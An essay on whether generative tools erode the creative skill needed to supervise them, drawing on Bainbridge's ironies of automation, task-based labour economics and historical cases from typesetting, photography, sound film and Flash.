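# Whether generative tools strengthen or hollow out the creative expertise needed to supervise them

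## The question: can people supervise work they no longer make?

Generative tools are programs that produce finished text, images, sound or design from an instruction, usually a few words of ordinary language. Generative image tools came into wide public use in 2022. People who use generative tools spend less time making things and more time telling the tool what to make, then checking and fixing the results. Artists, designers and researchers disagree about whether people can do this well if they no longer draw, write or compose by hand, or never learned to.

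For *Where Does the Human End?* (2026), Meng, Chen and colleagues interviewed Chinese digital painters once a year from 2021 to 2025, starting with 17. One painter, P2, was 24 and had six years of experience when the interviews began. In 2022 she objected to image models because they used artists' drawings without permission. By 2024 she was using one to generate her backgrounds. By 2025 she was making three or four concept drawings a day with AI (a concept drawing settles how a character or place will look before a team builds it). Her company had once considered one a week fast. Her pay had hardly changed, and clients asked for more rounds of revision because she was quick. Painters across the group described a similar division of work, in which AI produced references, backgrounds and rough sketches, and they did the selection and correction themselves.

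P2 may be unusual. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) reports a survey of 378 professionals, mostly in North America and Europe, 85% of whom said they never use generative AI in their work. That figure probably overstates how common refusal is, because the team recruited largely through the first author's online contacts and told people that the survey concerned effects on the workplace, which tends to attract those with a grievance. Still, 45% of the respondents came across AI-generated images in their practice every day, and some had to work from images that clients had generated, so artists can end up repairing a tool's output without choosing to use the tool.

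### Four steps of supervision

Supervising a generative tool takes four steps: instructing it, noticing what is wrong in its output, finding the cause, and correcting the fault. Someone who only picks the best of twenty images is curating, and can skip the last two steps.

Suppose P2's next commission is a building for a game. The games site Kotaku described a video of similar work, in which an artist at Epic Games runs an unfinished building through Nano Banana, an image generator and editor, to get clean views of it from a new angle. The result looks fine at a glance, but on closer inspection the central sign tower has changed shape, and odd details have appeared or vanished around the windows. The artist then has to fix the picture by hand.

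Anyone can type an instruction, but people without experience of the craft may ask for the wrong thing. An anonymous artist in Creative Bloq's *AI was supposed to make artists' work easier* complained that non-artists had grown so used to polished output that they found it hard to imagine what a sketch might look like. This is one person's account, but a client who can only respond to finished pictures cannot guide the work at the sketch stage, when changes are easy.

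The artist who designed the tower can easily notice the error, but it is harder for a newcomer, who sees a plausible building. The remedy depends on the cause, which might be that the tool got the perspective wrong or that it replaced the tower with a different object. Someone who has drawn many buildings in perspective seems better placed to tell which, but that is a guess about how people learn, and someone might acquire the same knowledge by studying pictures. Only correcting the picture by hand requires, by definition, the ability to draw. A supervisor can instead try a new instruction, though this may introduce mistakes elsewhere in the picture.

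The dispute is therefore about how making skill relates to creative judgement. Making skill is the ability to produce a piece of work oneself, without the generative tool. Creative judgement is the ability to tell better work from worse and to say why. *What We Risk Losing When Creating Gets Easy* (Saharan, Saharan and colleagues, 2026) describes judgement as largely tacit, a sense of what a work needs when no rule gives the answer. If this is right, good judges may often be unable to explain their judgements, and a supervisor who cannot explain why a work is flawed will struggle to find the causes.

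Deskilling is a fall in the skill that a job demands or that its workers have. One can fall without the other. P2's job, for example, may require less drawing than it did in 2021 even though she draws as well as ever. Skill decay occurs if her own ability fades because she seldom uses it. A beginner who joins her trade now and lets a tool do the drawing from the first day has no drawing skill to lose. The beginner's risk is missed learning, in which a skill never forms because the tool did the work that would have taught it. Tests on experienced people can detect skill decay but not missed learning.

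### The case that judgement is what remains

On the optimistic view, generative tools remove drudgery, let more people do creative work, and leave judgement as the part worth paying for. *Art and the science of generative AI* (Epstein, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2023), an early statement of this view, compares the tools with photography and calls them a new medium that would threaten jobs in the short term and later lead to new kinds of creative work. It also points to digital music, which let people make music without learning to play an instrument and allowed more complex arrangements with many more contributors. The number of jobs in computer animation grew, although traditional animators had expected computers to replace them.

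The designer Andrew Shea made the point about skill more directly in *No shortcuts*, published by It's Nice That in August 2026. Typesetters once spent years learning to pull metal letters by touch from a wooden tray, the California job case, fast enough to keep up with a running press. The tray is obsolete, but Shea wrote that the judgement such a tool "was built to partner with" survives. On this reading, a craft combines lasting judgement with techniques that change with the equipment, and people in every generation mistake their own techniques for the part that lasts.

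A defender can also argue that people can learn to supervise by doing it. Saharan and colleagues wrote their paper partly as an argument between two invented voices, a Skeptic and an Enthusiast. The Enthusiast holds that people have to work out what they wanted when a prompt yields the wrong picture. The Enthusiast adds that the limits of older tools shaped the older generation's judgement, so there is no neutral standard for calling the new kind of judgement worse. Epstein and colleagues wanted tools predictable enough for users to learn to anticipate the results of their actions. If such tools are achievable, P2's successor could become a good supervisor through practice.

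I put the most weight on that last argument, because the historical comparisons mostly concern whether art and artists survive a new technology, not whether someone who cannot draw can find the fault in a drawing. A typesetter who moved to a computer still decided where the words went, whereas a generative tool can produce a finished layout. Epstein and colleagues partly conceded this when they worried that generating ideas very quickly might remove the early period of prototyping. They disclosed that two of the fourteen worked for Adobe, which makes generative tools, and that three had consulted for OpenAI.

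### Bainbridge's argument

The pessimistic view predates generative tools. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She wrote that designers may think human operators unreliable and try to remove them from the system. They automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually still has to check that the automatic system is working and take over when it is not.

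Taking over manual control requires a skill that the operator has stopped using. Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators make the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a veteran who has spent a long time watching may perform like a beginner when taking over. The veteran also becomes worse at diagnosis, because it is hard to tell a fault in the plant from the effects of one's own clumsy adjustment. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

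Knowledge also suffers, because people recall more easily what they use often. Bainbridge argued that operators develop the understanding they need to improvise in unfamiliar situations only through use and feedback. Classroom teaching without practice has little lasting effect. She reported a concern that automated plants monitored by former manual operators were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. P2, who drew for six years before the tools arrived, is in the same position as those former operators.

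Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. In manual plants they might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to step in suddenly lacks that feel. An illustrator who receives a finished image in seconds lacks similar knowledge, because she made none of the decisions behind it, such as where to put each window.

Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, the operator has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", because the company installed the computer to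 do the job better than the operator, and it is unclear on what grounds the operator should overrule it.

Bainbridge concluded that automation gives people a job that only someone still in hands-on control could do. Anthropic, an AI company, much later used the phrase "paradox of supervision" for a similar worry. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to intervene in them.

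Not all of this carries over to illustration. A picture doesn't change while P2 studies it, so she can take as long as her deadline allows, and the difficulties caused by speed largely disappear. Faults are also common. P14, a hobbyist in the same interviews, sketches by hand, lets AI add the base colours, then fixes what looks off, and reports that "there's always something". Bainbridge made an exception for processes with frequent alarms, because their operators get plenty of experience of controlling the process and thinking about it. Constant repair may keep an illustrator in practice in the same way. If so, the danger would grow as the tools improve and faults become rarer. But creative work looks harder to supervise than a plant in one respect, because engineers can display the target value next to the actual one and no such number exists for a drawing.

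### The chain of claims

Someone who believes that generative tools hollow out the expertise needed to supervise them has to defend five claims:

1. The tool takes over the making.
2. People therefore practise making less.
3. Their making skill falls, or never forms.
4. Their creative judgement falls with it.
5. Errors pass that a better judge would have caught.

If each claim had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all of them are true would be about 33%. These figures are only illustrative, and in practice each claim is a matter of degree. But good evidence for one claim, such as a drop in the hours people spend drawing, does little to establish the others.

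AI may take over only part of the work. P14 still does three of four stages by hand. P6, a professional, uses AI for backgrounds and colour references but never for a character's face, because she would feel she was "just approving someone else's work". Such limits are easier to keep without a production schedule. P10, another professional, disliked AI art but said in 2024 that there was no choice, since colleagues were already using it.

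People may also keep practising where the tool does take over. An illustrator who repairs several pictures a day is still drawing, though perhaps only the small parts that the tool gets wrong, which may be poor practice for composing a whole picture. Bainbridge's claim that physical skills decay applied particularly to fine control and timing, so an illustrator might lose a steady line sooner than a grasp of perspective. It could also be that everyone who learned before 2022 keeps their skill, while those who came after lack it.

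The two positions differ most on whether making work teaches people to judge it. Saharan and colleagues describe how it might. A designer draws a line, sees that it fails, redraws it, and after many such attempts learns to tell what works from what doesn't. Their Skeptic replies to the Enthusiast that prompting teaches people to express themselves in words, outside the medium in which the work will exist. This is a position paper, so it proposes a mechanism but offers little evidence of how large the effect is. Editors and picture buyers may well learn to judge by looking and comparing, while making little themselves.

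Losing the ability to make work could do harm even if people kept their judgement. A supervisor with perfect judgement who cannot draw could see that the sign tower is wrong, but could fix it only by asking the tool to try again or finding someone who can draw.

The last link can fail because other people catch the error. Epic Games says that its artists' work goes through continual reviews before it enters a game. Errors can also increase without any loss of skill. P2 has far less time to look at each concept drawing at three or four a day than she had at one a week, and a tired expert in a hurry will miss things that the same expert would have caught in 2021. A rise in missed errors would therefore not show that anyone's judgement had declined unless skill and time spent were also measured.

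## Which parts of a craft a tool takes over, and who gains

Economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A book designer might read the manuscript, think up a cover, draw the picture, place the type and prepare files for the printer. A new tool usually takes over some of these tasks and leaves the rest. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, the economist James Bessen (2016) traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census through to 2010 and found that only one, elevator operator, had disappeared mainly because of automation. The effect of a generative tool on a designer's skill and pay therefore depends on which tasks it takes over.

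Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, gave the best-known pessimistic account in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that managers in capitalist firms try to separate the planning of work from the doing of it. One motive is cost, because a firm that hires a craftsman for a whole job pays a craftsman's wage for the simple parts too. If the firm splits up the job, it can pay that wage only for the difficult parts and hire cheaper workers for the rest. The other motive is control, since managers cannot easily set the pace of work that only the workers understand.

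One of Braverman's examples was the numerically controlled machine tool, which cuts metal by following a program. A machinist used to read the drawing, work out the cuts and make them. With the new machines, a programmer in an office worked out the cuts, and an operator loaded the metal and watched. Braverman pointed out that machinists could have learned to write the programs, but managers preferred to give that work to someone else. If he was right, an illustrator using the same image generator could plan pictures at one studio and clean up other people's at another, depending on how managers divide the work.

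### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Braverman expected most workers to lose skill while a few planners kept it. In *Expertise*, the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson (2025) argued that automation can either raise or lower the expertise a job requires. Most jobs mix expert tasks, which only trained people can do well, with tasks that almost anyone can do. If a machine takes over the easy tasks, workers spend more of their time on the expert ones, so fewer people qualify for the job and pay rises. If it takes over the expert tasks, more people can do what is left, and pay falls as they enter the job.

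Their main example compares two kinds of clerk whose routine work moved onto computers between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost mostly filing and basic arithmetic, and kept harder work such as finding out why two sets of figures didn't match. Inventory clerks lost tracking and pricing, which had required some training, and kept counting and stocking.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
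|---|---|---|
| Workers, 1980 to 2018 | 1.62 million to 1.11 million (−32%) | 0.54 million to 1.48 million (+175%) |
| Hourly pay after inflation | $13.07 to $18.17 (+39%) | $14.30 to $12.43 (−13%) |

Inventory clerks earned more than accounting clerks in 1980 but about a third less in 2018. The pay figures fit the theory well. The employment figures are harder to interpret because online shopping created many warehouse jobs in the same decades. Autor and Thompson also acknowledged that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because each clerk could do more work.

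To test the idea more widely, they compared official descriptions of 303 US occupations from the 1970s and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They rated a task as more expert if its description used many rare words that occur mostly in one field, such as engineering. When an occupation's rating rose by one standard deviation (roughly the distance from an average occupation to one in the top sixth), its wages rose by about 18%. Occupations that became more expert also tended to employ fewer people.

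The tendency is too weak to forecast the pay of a single trade, because changes in expertise accounted for only about 4% of the variation in wage growth that other factors left unexplained. The measure also suits some trades better than others. It probably underrates the skill that goes into a drawing, for example, because "draw" and "sketch" are ordinary words.

### A designer's forty hours

Suppose a designer spends 10 hours a week working out ideas for book covers, 20 hours drawing them and 10 hours resizing and filing the images. Rate the expertise that these tasks need at 9, 7 and 2 out of 10. The average, weighted by hours, is

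(10 × 9 + 20 × 7 + 10 × 2) / 40 = 6.25.

Whether software takes over the resizing or the ideas, she loses one task and 10 hours. The average for the remaining 30 hours rises to 230/30, or 7.67, if she loses the resizing, and falls to 160/30, or 5.33, if she loses the ideas.

An image generator most obviously threatens the 20 hours of drawing. Without them, the designer has 20 hours of work left with an average expertise rating of 5.5, so the job looks less expert. But the hardest task, rated 9, remains. Autor and Thompson's model places everyone on a single ladder of expertise, where anyone who can do a task can also do every task rated below it. A newcomer would still have to reach 9, so under this model automating the drawing would not open the job to anyone new. But real skills don't follow a single ranking. A copywriter may have excellent ideas for covers but be unable to draw. The generator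 removes her main obstacle, so the designer now has to compete with her.

The calculations so far leave out the work the tool creates. Suppose the designer spends 5 hours a week instructing the generator and repairing its pictures. If that work rates 8, the average for her 25 hours is 6.0, close to where it started. If it rates only 3, the average is 5.0. Whether her new job is skilled depends on how hard supervision is, and the economics of tasks takes that difficulty as given.

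Generators seem to take easy tasks from some people and expert tasks from others. Autor and Thompson (2026) made this point about programmers in *Beyond Job Displacement*. Senior engineers can hand over routine code and spend more time on the system's overall structure. For junior engineers, writing code that works was the expert task and the main thing they had to offer. Illustration probably divides in a similar way. P6, the painter who lets AI do backgrounds but never a character's face, gives up a part she considers minor, while someone who paints backgrounds for a living would be giving up the whole job.

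Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, did a similar exercise for the whole economy in its January 2026 Economic Index report. It removed from each occupation the tasks that appeared in people's conversations with Claude, then estimated how many years of schooling the remaining tasks required. Tasks across the economy required 13.2 years on average, and those in the conversations required 14.4, so on balance jobs lost their more demanding parts. Technical writers, for example, lost reviewing published material and recommending revisions (16.4 years) but kept drawing sketches to illustrate it (13.6 years).

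This is a poor guide to creative work. Years of schooling barely measure how hard it is to draw, and an image generator could take over the sketches as well. The analysis also counted a task as lost if it appeared in conversations with Claude, whether or not Claude had replaced anyone.

Early evidence on pay mostly fits Autor and Thompson's theory. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey analysed hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries from before and after the release of ChatGPT. They found that wages rose where AI could do the less skilled parts of a job and fell where it could do the specialised parts (summarised in King's College London, *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs*, 2026). The rise was slight, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026). *AI in Demand* (Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt, 2025) found no notable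 effect on the average worker in Germany between 2017 and 2023, but experts with deep knowledge of their field gained and non-experts often lost. Most of that period came before generative tools were in wide use.

The evidence on hiring fits less well with the prediction that jobs become more numerous when they lose their expert tasks. The consultancy PwC estimated in its *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* that AI takes on the complex work in 52% of advertised jobs and the basic work in 22%. It described the first group as falling behind and the second as thriving. If "falling behind" includes hiring, this contradicts the prediction.

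The theory also assumes that one person has to do all the tasks in a job, but freelancers often sell a single task. A salaried designer who no longer draws still has her other 20 hours of work, whereas a freelancer who sold only drawings has nothing left to specialise in. *From Producing to Validating* (2026), a position paper on freelancers, argues that they are among the first to feel such shifts in demand and that they lack the mentoring and support an employer might provide. It predicts that the resulting loss of skill will compound, but does not measure this.

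### From hot metal to desktop publishing

Typesetting is a useful test because computers took over its tasks one after another. From the 1890s, printers set most newspapers, and many books, in hot metal. The operator of a Linotype machine typed a line of text on a keyboard, and the machine lined up small brass moulds and cast the line as a strip of lead alloy. The operator had to decide where to end each line and which word to hyphenate so that the spaces came out even. Other compositors fitted the strips and headlines into a page-sized frame, reading the type in mirror image.

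In the 1960s computer programs began to handle line endings, spacing and hyphenation, so the operator could type continuously. More than a thousand computerised typesetting installations were running worldwide by 1969. Photographic typesetting then replaced lead type, and paste-up workers made up each page by cutting out strips of photographic paper and sticking them onto boards.

Before desktop publishing, designers and typesetters had separate jobs. As Bessen describes it, a designer would draw a page and send it to the typesetters, who produced a pasted-up version, and the designer would then mark changes for them to make. Desktop publishing software, which spread in the 1980s, let designers see the composed page on a screen and make the changes themselves. Employment of typesetters and compositors fell, while employment of graphic designers rose. *Number of Employees per US Commercial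 Printing Establishment*, from the trade site WhatTheyThink, reports that desktop publishing, digital printing and making plates directly from computer files together nearly eliminated the need for departments that prepare pages for the press. Printers' customers now do much of the composition themselves, according to Firsthand's career guide *Printing Industry Outlook*.

Typesetting shrank after computers took over its expert tasks. Under Autor and Thompson's theory, it should have become a larger and worse-paid trade, as inventory work did. The theory assumes that the work a machine cannot do stays with the people who did it before. In typesetting, that work was mainly arranging the page and adjusting it until it looked right, and it went to designers, who were already making many of those decisions.

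Typesetting is one of several awkward cases. Autor and Thompson found four occupations, including telephone operators, in which employment collapsed, contrary to their model. Their estimates of the effect on employment are more precise without these four.

An illustrator could end up in the typesetter's position. If the art director or client who used to give the illustrator instructions can generate and adjust pictures directly, they may not need an illustrator to supervise the tool.

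### Growing occupations and losing workers

Bessen found similar substitution across detailed US occupations from 1980 to 2013. Occupations that used computers more grew faster, by about 1.7% a year at the average level of use. But an occupation grew more slowly when other workers in the same industry used computers, because some of its work moved to them. Subtracting those losses left a net gain of about 0.45% a year. Well-paid jobs grew and low-paid jobs shrank. These are associations, and firms may have bought more computers for occupations that were growing anyway.

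An occupation can grow while machines do more of its work if demand rises enough. Bessen gives the example of weaving, where machines took over 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the 19th century, yet the number of weavers rose because people bought so much more of the cheaper cloth. If every concept artist sped up as much as P2, from one drawing a week to three or four a day, clients would have to want fifteen to twenty times as many drawings to keep them all employed, which is possible but would be a very large increase.

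Computer use was also associated with wider pay gaps within occupations. Bessen argues that new skills are costly to learn, so only some workers acquire them. He estimated that this could account for 45% of the growth since 1990 in the gap between the middle and the top tenth of US wages. Designers' average pay might therefore rise while many designers gain little.

Bessen counted jobs, so a typesetter who loses her job and a school-leaver who becomes a designer cancel out. In *Technology-Skill Complementarity and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021) followed individual workers instead. They compared the text of important patents with descriptions of each occupation's tasks to identify when new technology affected a given kind of work. They then used US social security records to track the earnings of people who had been doing that work, even if they later changed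 employer or occupation.

When exposure to new technology was one standard deviation higher, later earnings were 1.3% lower for the average worker and 2.5% lower for workers who had been among the best paid in their occupation and industry. Older and less educated workers also lost more than average. Among the top 5% of earners, the chance of being in the worst tenth for wage growth rose by 1.26 percentage points, about three times the increase for the average worker.

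The best workers lose most because high pay often reflects mastery of the current method. Kogan and colleagues quote a 1934 account of glassmaking, in which the wages of skilled blowers and their assistants had fallen by 40% by 1905, after a machine was introduced that did their work. Skilled people as a group can still do well during such a change, because those whose skills remain useful become scarcer. An illustrator known for a laborious technique might be more at risk than a lower-paid colleague with a wider range.

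The two sets of findings are compatible, and Bessen's later work agrees with Kogan's. Boston University School of Law's *Automation Doesn’t Mean Automatic Unemployment* describes a study in which he and his colleagues followed about five million Dutch workers between 2000 and 2016. Over five years, workers at firms that invested in automation lost an average of 11% of one year's earnings. Bessen, who wrote desktop publishing software in the 1980s, recalled that many typesetters learned computer skills and became desktop publishers, but he gave no figure. Autor and Thompson think new kinds of expertise typically benefit different workers from those whose expertise has become obsolete.

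Autor and Thompson's wage data don't show how much existing workers lose. Average pay in an occupation falls if less skilled people join it at lower wages, even when nobody already there takes a pay cut. Autor and Thompson tried to separate this effect from falling pay for the same worker, but their estimates were too imprecise. Kogan's method avoids this problem, so it provides better evidence on what might happen to someone who already draws for a living.

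### What happened to the typesetters' knowledge

Some of what typesetters knew, such as how to hyphenate words and space lines, became rules that software could apply, though the early results were often worse than hot metal. In 1977 the computer scientist Donald Knuth received proofs for a new edition of one of his books, which the publisher had moved from hot metal to photographic typesetting. He disliked them so much that he began writing his own typesetting program, TeX. Knuth was not a typesetter, so evidently someone outside a trade can notice when its standards drop. Fixing the problem, though, took him years of studying how good typesetters and type designers had worked.

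Designers already knew other parts of the craft, such as how to choose a typeface and what a reader should see first. They now also had to handle details that a good typesetter might have fixed without asking, such as an awkward gap between two capitals or a short word stranded at the top of a column. Other skills, such as reading metal type in mirror image, stopped being useful.

The printed page also lost a second check. A typesetter used to handle every page that a designer had drawn, and could query an instruction that looked wrong. A designer who composes the page alone has to catch her own mistakes. Employment figures don't measure this loss, because they count the typesetters who left and not the bad line breaks that got through afterwards.

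Desktop publishing gave designers more practice at making pages. A designer who had once marked up a proof and waited for it to come back could now move a line of type, see the result at once and move it again, dozens of times in an afternoon. This was a good way to learn much of what typesetters had known. An image generator removes this kind of practice, so even if typographic judgement survived the decline of typesetting as a trade, that is weak evidence that judgement about drawing will survive when fewer people draw.

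## What photography, sound film and the end of Flash did to skilled creative workers

Photography did not end painting, as defenders of generative tools often point out. The narrower question for supervision is what the people who worked with a new medium still did for themselves. Typesetters' knowledge, for example, partly survived because designers went on making pages. Three questions apply to photography, sound film and Adobe Flash (software for animated websites and games, which Apple refused to support on its phones and tablets): which skill lost its market, where did the workers go, and had the people who judged the new product ever made the old one?

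### Portrait painters and the camera

Before 1839, anyone who wanted a likeness had to find someone who could draw. Many bought portrait miniatures, paintings small enough to wear in a brooch or carry in a pocket. The daguerreotype, a photograph on a metal plate, offered an accurate likeness for less money. On the usual account, it ruined the miniature painters and badly hurt other portraitists.

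Some painters changed trades quickly. In an essay comparing generative AI with photography, Menick reports that the historian Aaron Scharf found miniaturists turning to photography as early as 1841. Henry Collen, a former miniature painter to Queen Victoria, became London's first professional user of the calotype, an early process with paper negatives. *A technological revolution in miniature* (2009) quotes a museum caption saying that many miniaturists "at the cheaper end of the market" took up photography. Their customers presumably cared most about price and accuracy, where the camera had the advantage.

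The photography historian Hans Rooseboom doubts that photography hurt painters much. PetaPixel's *If AI is Killing Photography, Does That Mean Photography Killed Painting?* (2022) summarises his study of Dutch artists, in which he found only one report of a painter displaced by photography. The report, from 1874, concerns a portraitist who had died close to poverty, and its writer blamed his many children first and photography second. Other painters complained of too little work, but painters had done so before photography existed. In 1846 the painter Jan Adam Kruseman described Dutch art as reviving after a long slump. He listed fashion and public taste among the things that held it back, but did not mention photography. Menick adds, from the same study, that miniature painting in the Netherlands was already declining before 1839.

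Rooseboom's findings count against the claim that photography alone destroyed a healthy trade, but they are much weaker evidence that painters did well. Rooseboom wrote that there are "barely any hard figures at all" on how many portrait painters there were or what they earned. A cheap miniaturist who gave up in 1850 and became a clerk probably left no letters. The painter Jan Veth complained in a letter that he had more commissions than he could finish, but he wrote it in 1910, long after the weaker competitors would have left. Tax records and occupational censuses would be better evidence, but *De schaduw van de fotograaf* (Rooseboom, 2006) used both to study the photographers of five Dutch cities, not the painters.

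Photography also took a long time to reach some markets. Rooseboom's *Grafiek naar vroege foto's, 1839-1870* explains that printers could not print photographs in ink on a press, so they kept issuing large numbers of engravings and lithographs after 1839. An engraver of street scenes therefore had more time to adjust than a miniaturist did. Illustrators today have no such protection, because a generated image can go straight into a magazine layout.

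### Painters who corrected photographs

Painters could add the colour that early photographs lacked and fix many of their other faults. Colourists applied watercolour, oil or crayon to the surface. Retouchers pencilled over lines on the negative so that wrinkles printed paler. Fine Books Magazine's *Creative Destruction and the Photography Revolution* claims that most portrait painters turned to colouring photographs, and cites an 1857 article in *Harper's Weekly*. No one can know whether most did without a count, but some cases are documented. Henry Colton Shumway, a New York miniaturist whose paintings had sold for as much as $300, gave up miniatures and began colouring daguerreotypes.

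Shumway's second career resembles the work that P2, the Chinese concept artist, does with generated backgrounds. Both used their earlier training to correct pictures made by a machine. A colourist had to know how much red to put in a cheek and how dark a shadow could be before it looked like a bruise. Colouring was itself painting, so it maintained the colourist's skills and could teach a beginner a good deal, whereas an illustrator who corrects a picture by typing another instruction gets no practice in painting.

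Sitters and their families judged the finished portrait. They had judged painted portraits too, and most had never painted one, so photography changed little about who judged portraits. They were often unhappy with their photographs. Brevern, writing on photographic likeness, notes that sitters commonly failed to recognise themselves, and quotes Charles Darwin wondering how he could have a single friend if he looked as his photograph suggested.

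Someone who cannot draw can still reject a bad likeness of a face she knows, but a client who orders a picture of an imaginary building has nothing to compare it with. Even in portrait photography, the sitter could say only that the picture looked wrong. Someone in the studio had to work out whether the problem was the light, the pose or the exposure, and in photography's early years that person was sometimes a trained painter.

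### What happened to the theatre musicians

Silent films had live music. A small cinema employed a pianist or organist, or a group of up to seven, while the grandest theatres had orchestras of 50 to 75. Sound film put the music on a disc or on the film itself. Playing an instrument was still a valuable skill, because musicians had to make the recordings, but the market for playing live in cinemas disappeared.

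About 1,300 American cinemas had sound equipment in January 1929, and 13,128 had it two years later. Owners had a strong reason to hurry, because the equipment cost between $9,000 and $15,000, while a 15-piece orchestra could cost close to $50,000 a year, according to *Music History* (2010), an article in the musicians' union magazine Allegro.

The best-known estimate of the losses comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931), whose *Effects of Technological Changes upon Employment in the Amusement Industry* concluded that sound film had displaced about half of all theatre musicians. The bureau based this on payments to a defence fund, for which the American Federation of Musicians, the main union, collected 2% of its working members' income. The number of theatre musicians who paid fell from 19,780 in the year to mid-1929 to 9,795 two years later. The bureau printed the difference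 as 9,885, but its figures give 9,985.

The Depression began during those two years, so sound film may not have caused the whole fall. Some theatres that had combined films with variety acts cut the acts and their musicians to save money. In July 1931 the British Minister of Labour told Parliament that 4,478 musicians were out of work, and that she had no information on how far talking films were responsible (Hansard (1931)).

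The US Bureau of Labor Statistics tried to separate the effects of sound film from those of the Depression by studying Washington, D.C., which it believed the Depression had hit less than other cities of its size. Every cinema there had installed sound by mid-1930, and a union agreement that October let the owners cut their orchestras. Cinemas for white audiences dismissed 108 of their 178 musicians, and cinemas for black audiences dismissed 21 of 23. *Effects of Technological Changes Upon Employment in the Motion-Picture Theaters of Washington, D. C.* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1931), the bureau's second report, traced what had become of 101 white musicians about a year later.

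| Situation in 1931 | Musicians |
|---|---|
| Full-time work in music | 11 |
| Part-time work in music | 19 |
| Work outside music | 21 |
| No job | 22 |
| Left Washington | 20 |
| Unknown | 8 |

Investigators visited about 50 of the musicians at home and published 17 of their stories. One man had been studying law while he played, and he started work as a lawyer a week after he was dismissed. A pianist who also worked in advertising did better than before. A 53-year-old who had played grand opera in Germany and led several orchestras now worked in a music shop and played in a band for $25 a week. In these few cases, a second trade helped more than exceptional musical skill.

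Sound film also created jobs. A silent projector had needed one licensed operator and a boy to help him, while a sound projector usually needed two licensed operators. Cinema chains claimed to have hired more projectionists than they had dismissed musicians. Even if that was true, the new projectionists were not former musicians. In Washington, many had been operators' assistants, and their pay rose from about $15 a week to at least $40.

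### The few who played for everyone

A single recording could serve every cinema that showed the film, so the remaining work went to far fewer players. *The Birth of the Talkies*, a history of early sound film, quotes an April 1929 *New York Times* editorial that told musicians to be optimistic because studios that had once employed two to four players now kept two or more orchestras. The editorial's writer had not grasped how many thousands of musicians were looking for work. Successful composers gained much more than players did. Fox, for example, paid George and Ira Gershwin $100,000 for the songs and music of one film.

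Some players found work in radio, but the union's president estimated that only 500 to 600 in the country made a living from it. In Washington, 81 musicians shared $5,086 for four weeks of broadcasting in April 1931, or about $63 each. Players in cinema orchestras had usually earned $75 to $90 a week.

The union spent heavily to persuade the public that live music was better. It had raised $1.5 million by the end of 1928, and one of its advertisements showed an iron man tearing the strings from a harp while an angel wept. Weekly cinema attendance still rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930. Allegro takes this to mean that audiences did not miss the orchestras. That may be true, but audiences were also paying to hear actors talk, and few could choose to see the same film with a live orchestra, so ticket sales can't show whether they thought the music had got worse. At least one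 expert, the Metropolitan Opera soprano Rosa Ponselle, thought it had. She said that sound films were somewhere between a hacksaw and Edison's first phonograph.

James Kraft's *Stage to Studio* (1996), the main history of the dispute, follows the union from Joseph Weber, who thought resisting new technology was futile, to James Petrillo, who replaced him in 1940. Petrillo called strikes against the record companies in 1942 and 1948, and forced employers to pay into funds for musicians who had lost work to recordings. Tim Brooks (1997) found many mistakes in the book about the early record industry but thought they did not undermine its account of the union.

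Audiences judged film music both before and after sound arrived, and most cinemagoers in either period had never played for a film. But sound removed a second judge, the silent cinema's organist, who had decided what suited each scene and could change it the next night if it fell flat. With sound, a few people in a studio made that decision once for every cinema. They were generally musicians themselves, so the supervisors still knew the craft, but there were far fewer of them, and nobody in the local cinema could correct a mistake they had let through.

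### How Flash disappeared while its pay held up

On 29 April 2010 Steve Jobs, then head of Apple, announced in a public letter that the iPhone and iPad would not support Flash. Designers and programmers had used Flash for games, advertisements and interactive pages. Learning it could take months or years, even for an experienced programmer. In *The Death of a Technical Skill*, Horton and Tambe (2020) studied the aftermath on a large online marketplace for freelance work, where they could see every vacancy, application, wage and hour worked.

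Vacancies for Flash work fell by more than 80% between 2010 and 2015, relative to vacancies for PHP, another web programming skill. The number of applicants per vacancy and hourly pay both stayed about the same, so Flash specialists did not crowd into the remaining jobs and undercut each other. Employers found the jobs no easier to fill. For those who still did Flash work, monthly hours rose from about 40 to nearly 60.

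Average pay held steady because workers left about as fast as the jobs did. Departures peaked around five months after Steve Jobs's 2010 letter criticizing Flash, when there was still plenty of Flash work, and fewer newcomers took it up. Horton and Tambe also compared Flash specialists with similar programmers who had other skills. The specialists began applying for more jobs, including jobs less like their previous ones. The steady average concealed a difference by age, as younger workers gained slightly in pay while older workers lost both pay and hours.

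People left Flash while it still paid well, and Horton and Tambe's model explains this by counting what a job teaches as part of its reward. Suppose that a career has two periods, and that a beginner in any skill produces 80% as much as an experienced worker and earns 80% of the full rate. The full rate for ordinary web programming is $20 an hour. Everyone knows that Flash will be gone by the second period, and everyone values a dollar in the second period at 90 cents now.

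A beginner who chooses web programming earns $16 now and $20 later, which is worth 16 + 0.9 × 20 = $34. A beginner who chooses Flash will have to start again as a web beginner on $16, worth $14.40 now. Flash must therefore pay the beginner $19.60 today to be equally attractive, which means a full rate of $24.50. In general, where *y* is a beginner's productivity and *β* is the value now of a dollar later,

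Flash rate / web rate = 1 + *β*(1 − *y*) / *y*.

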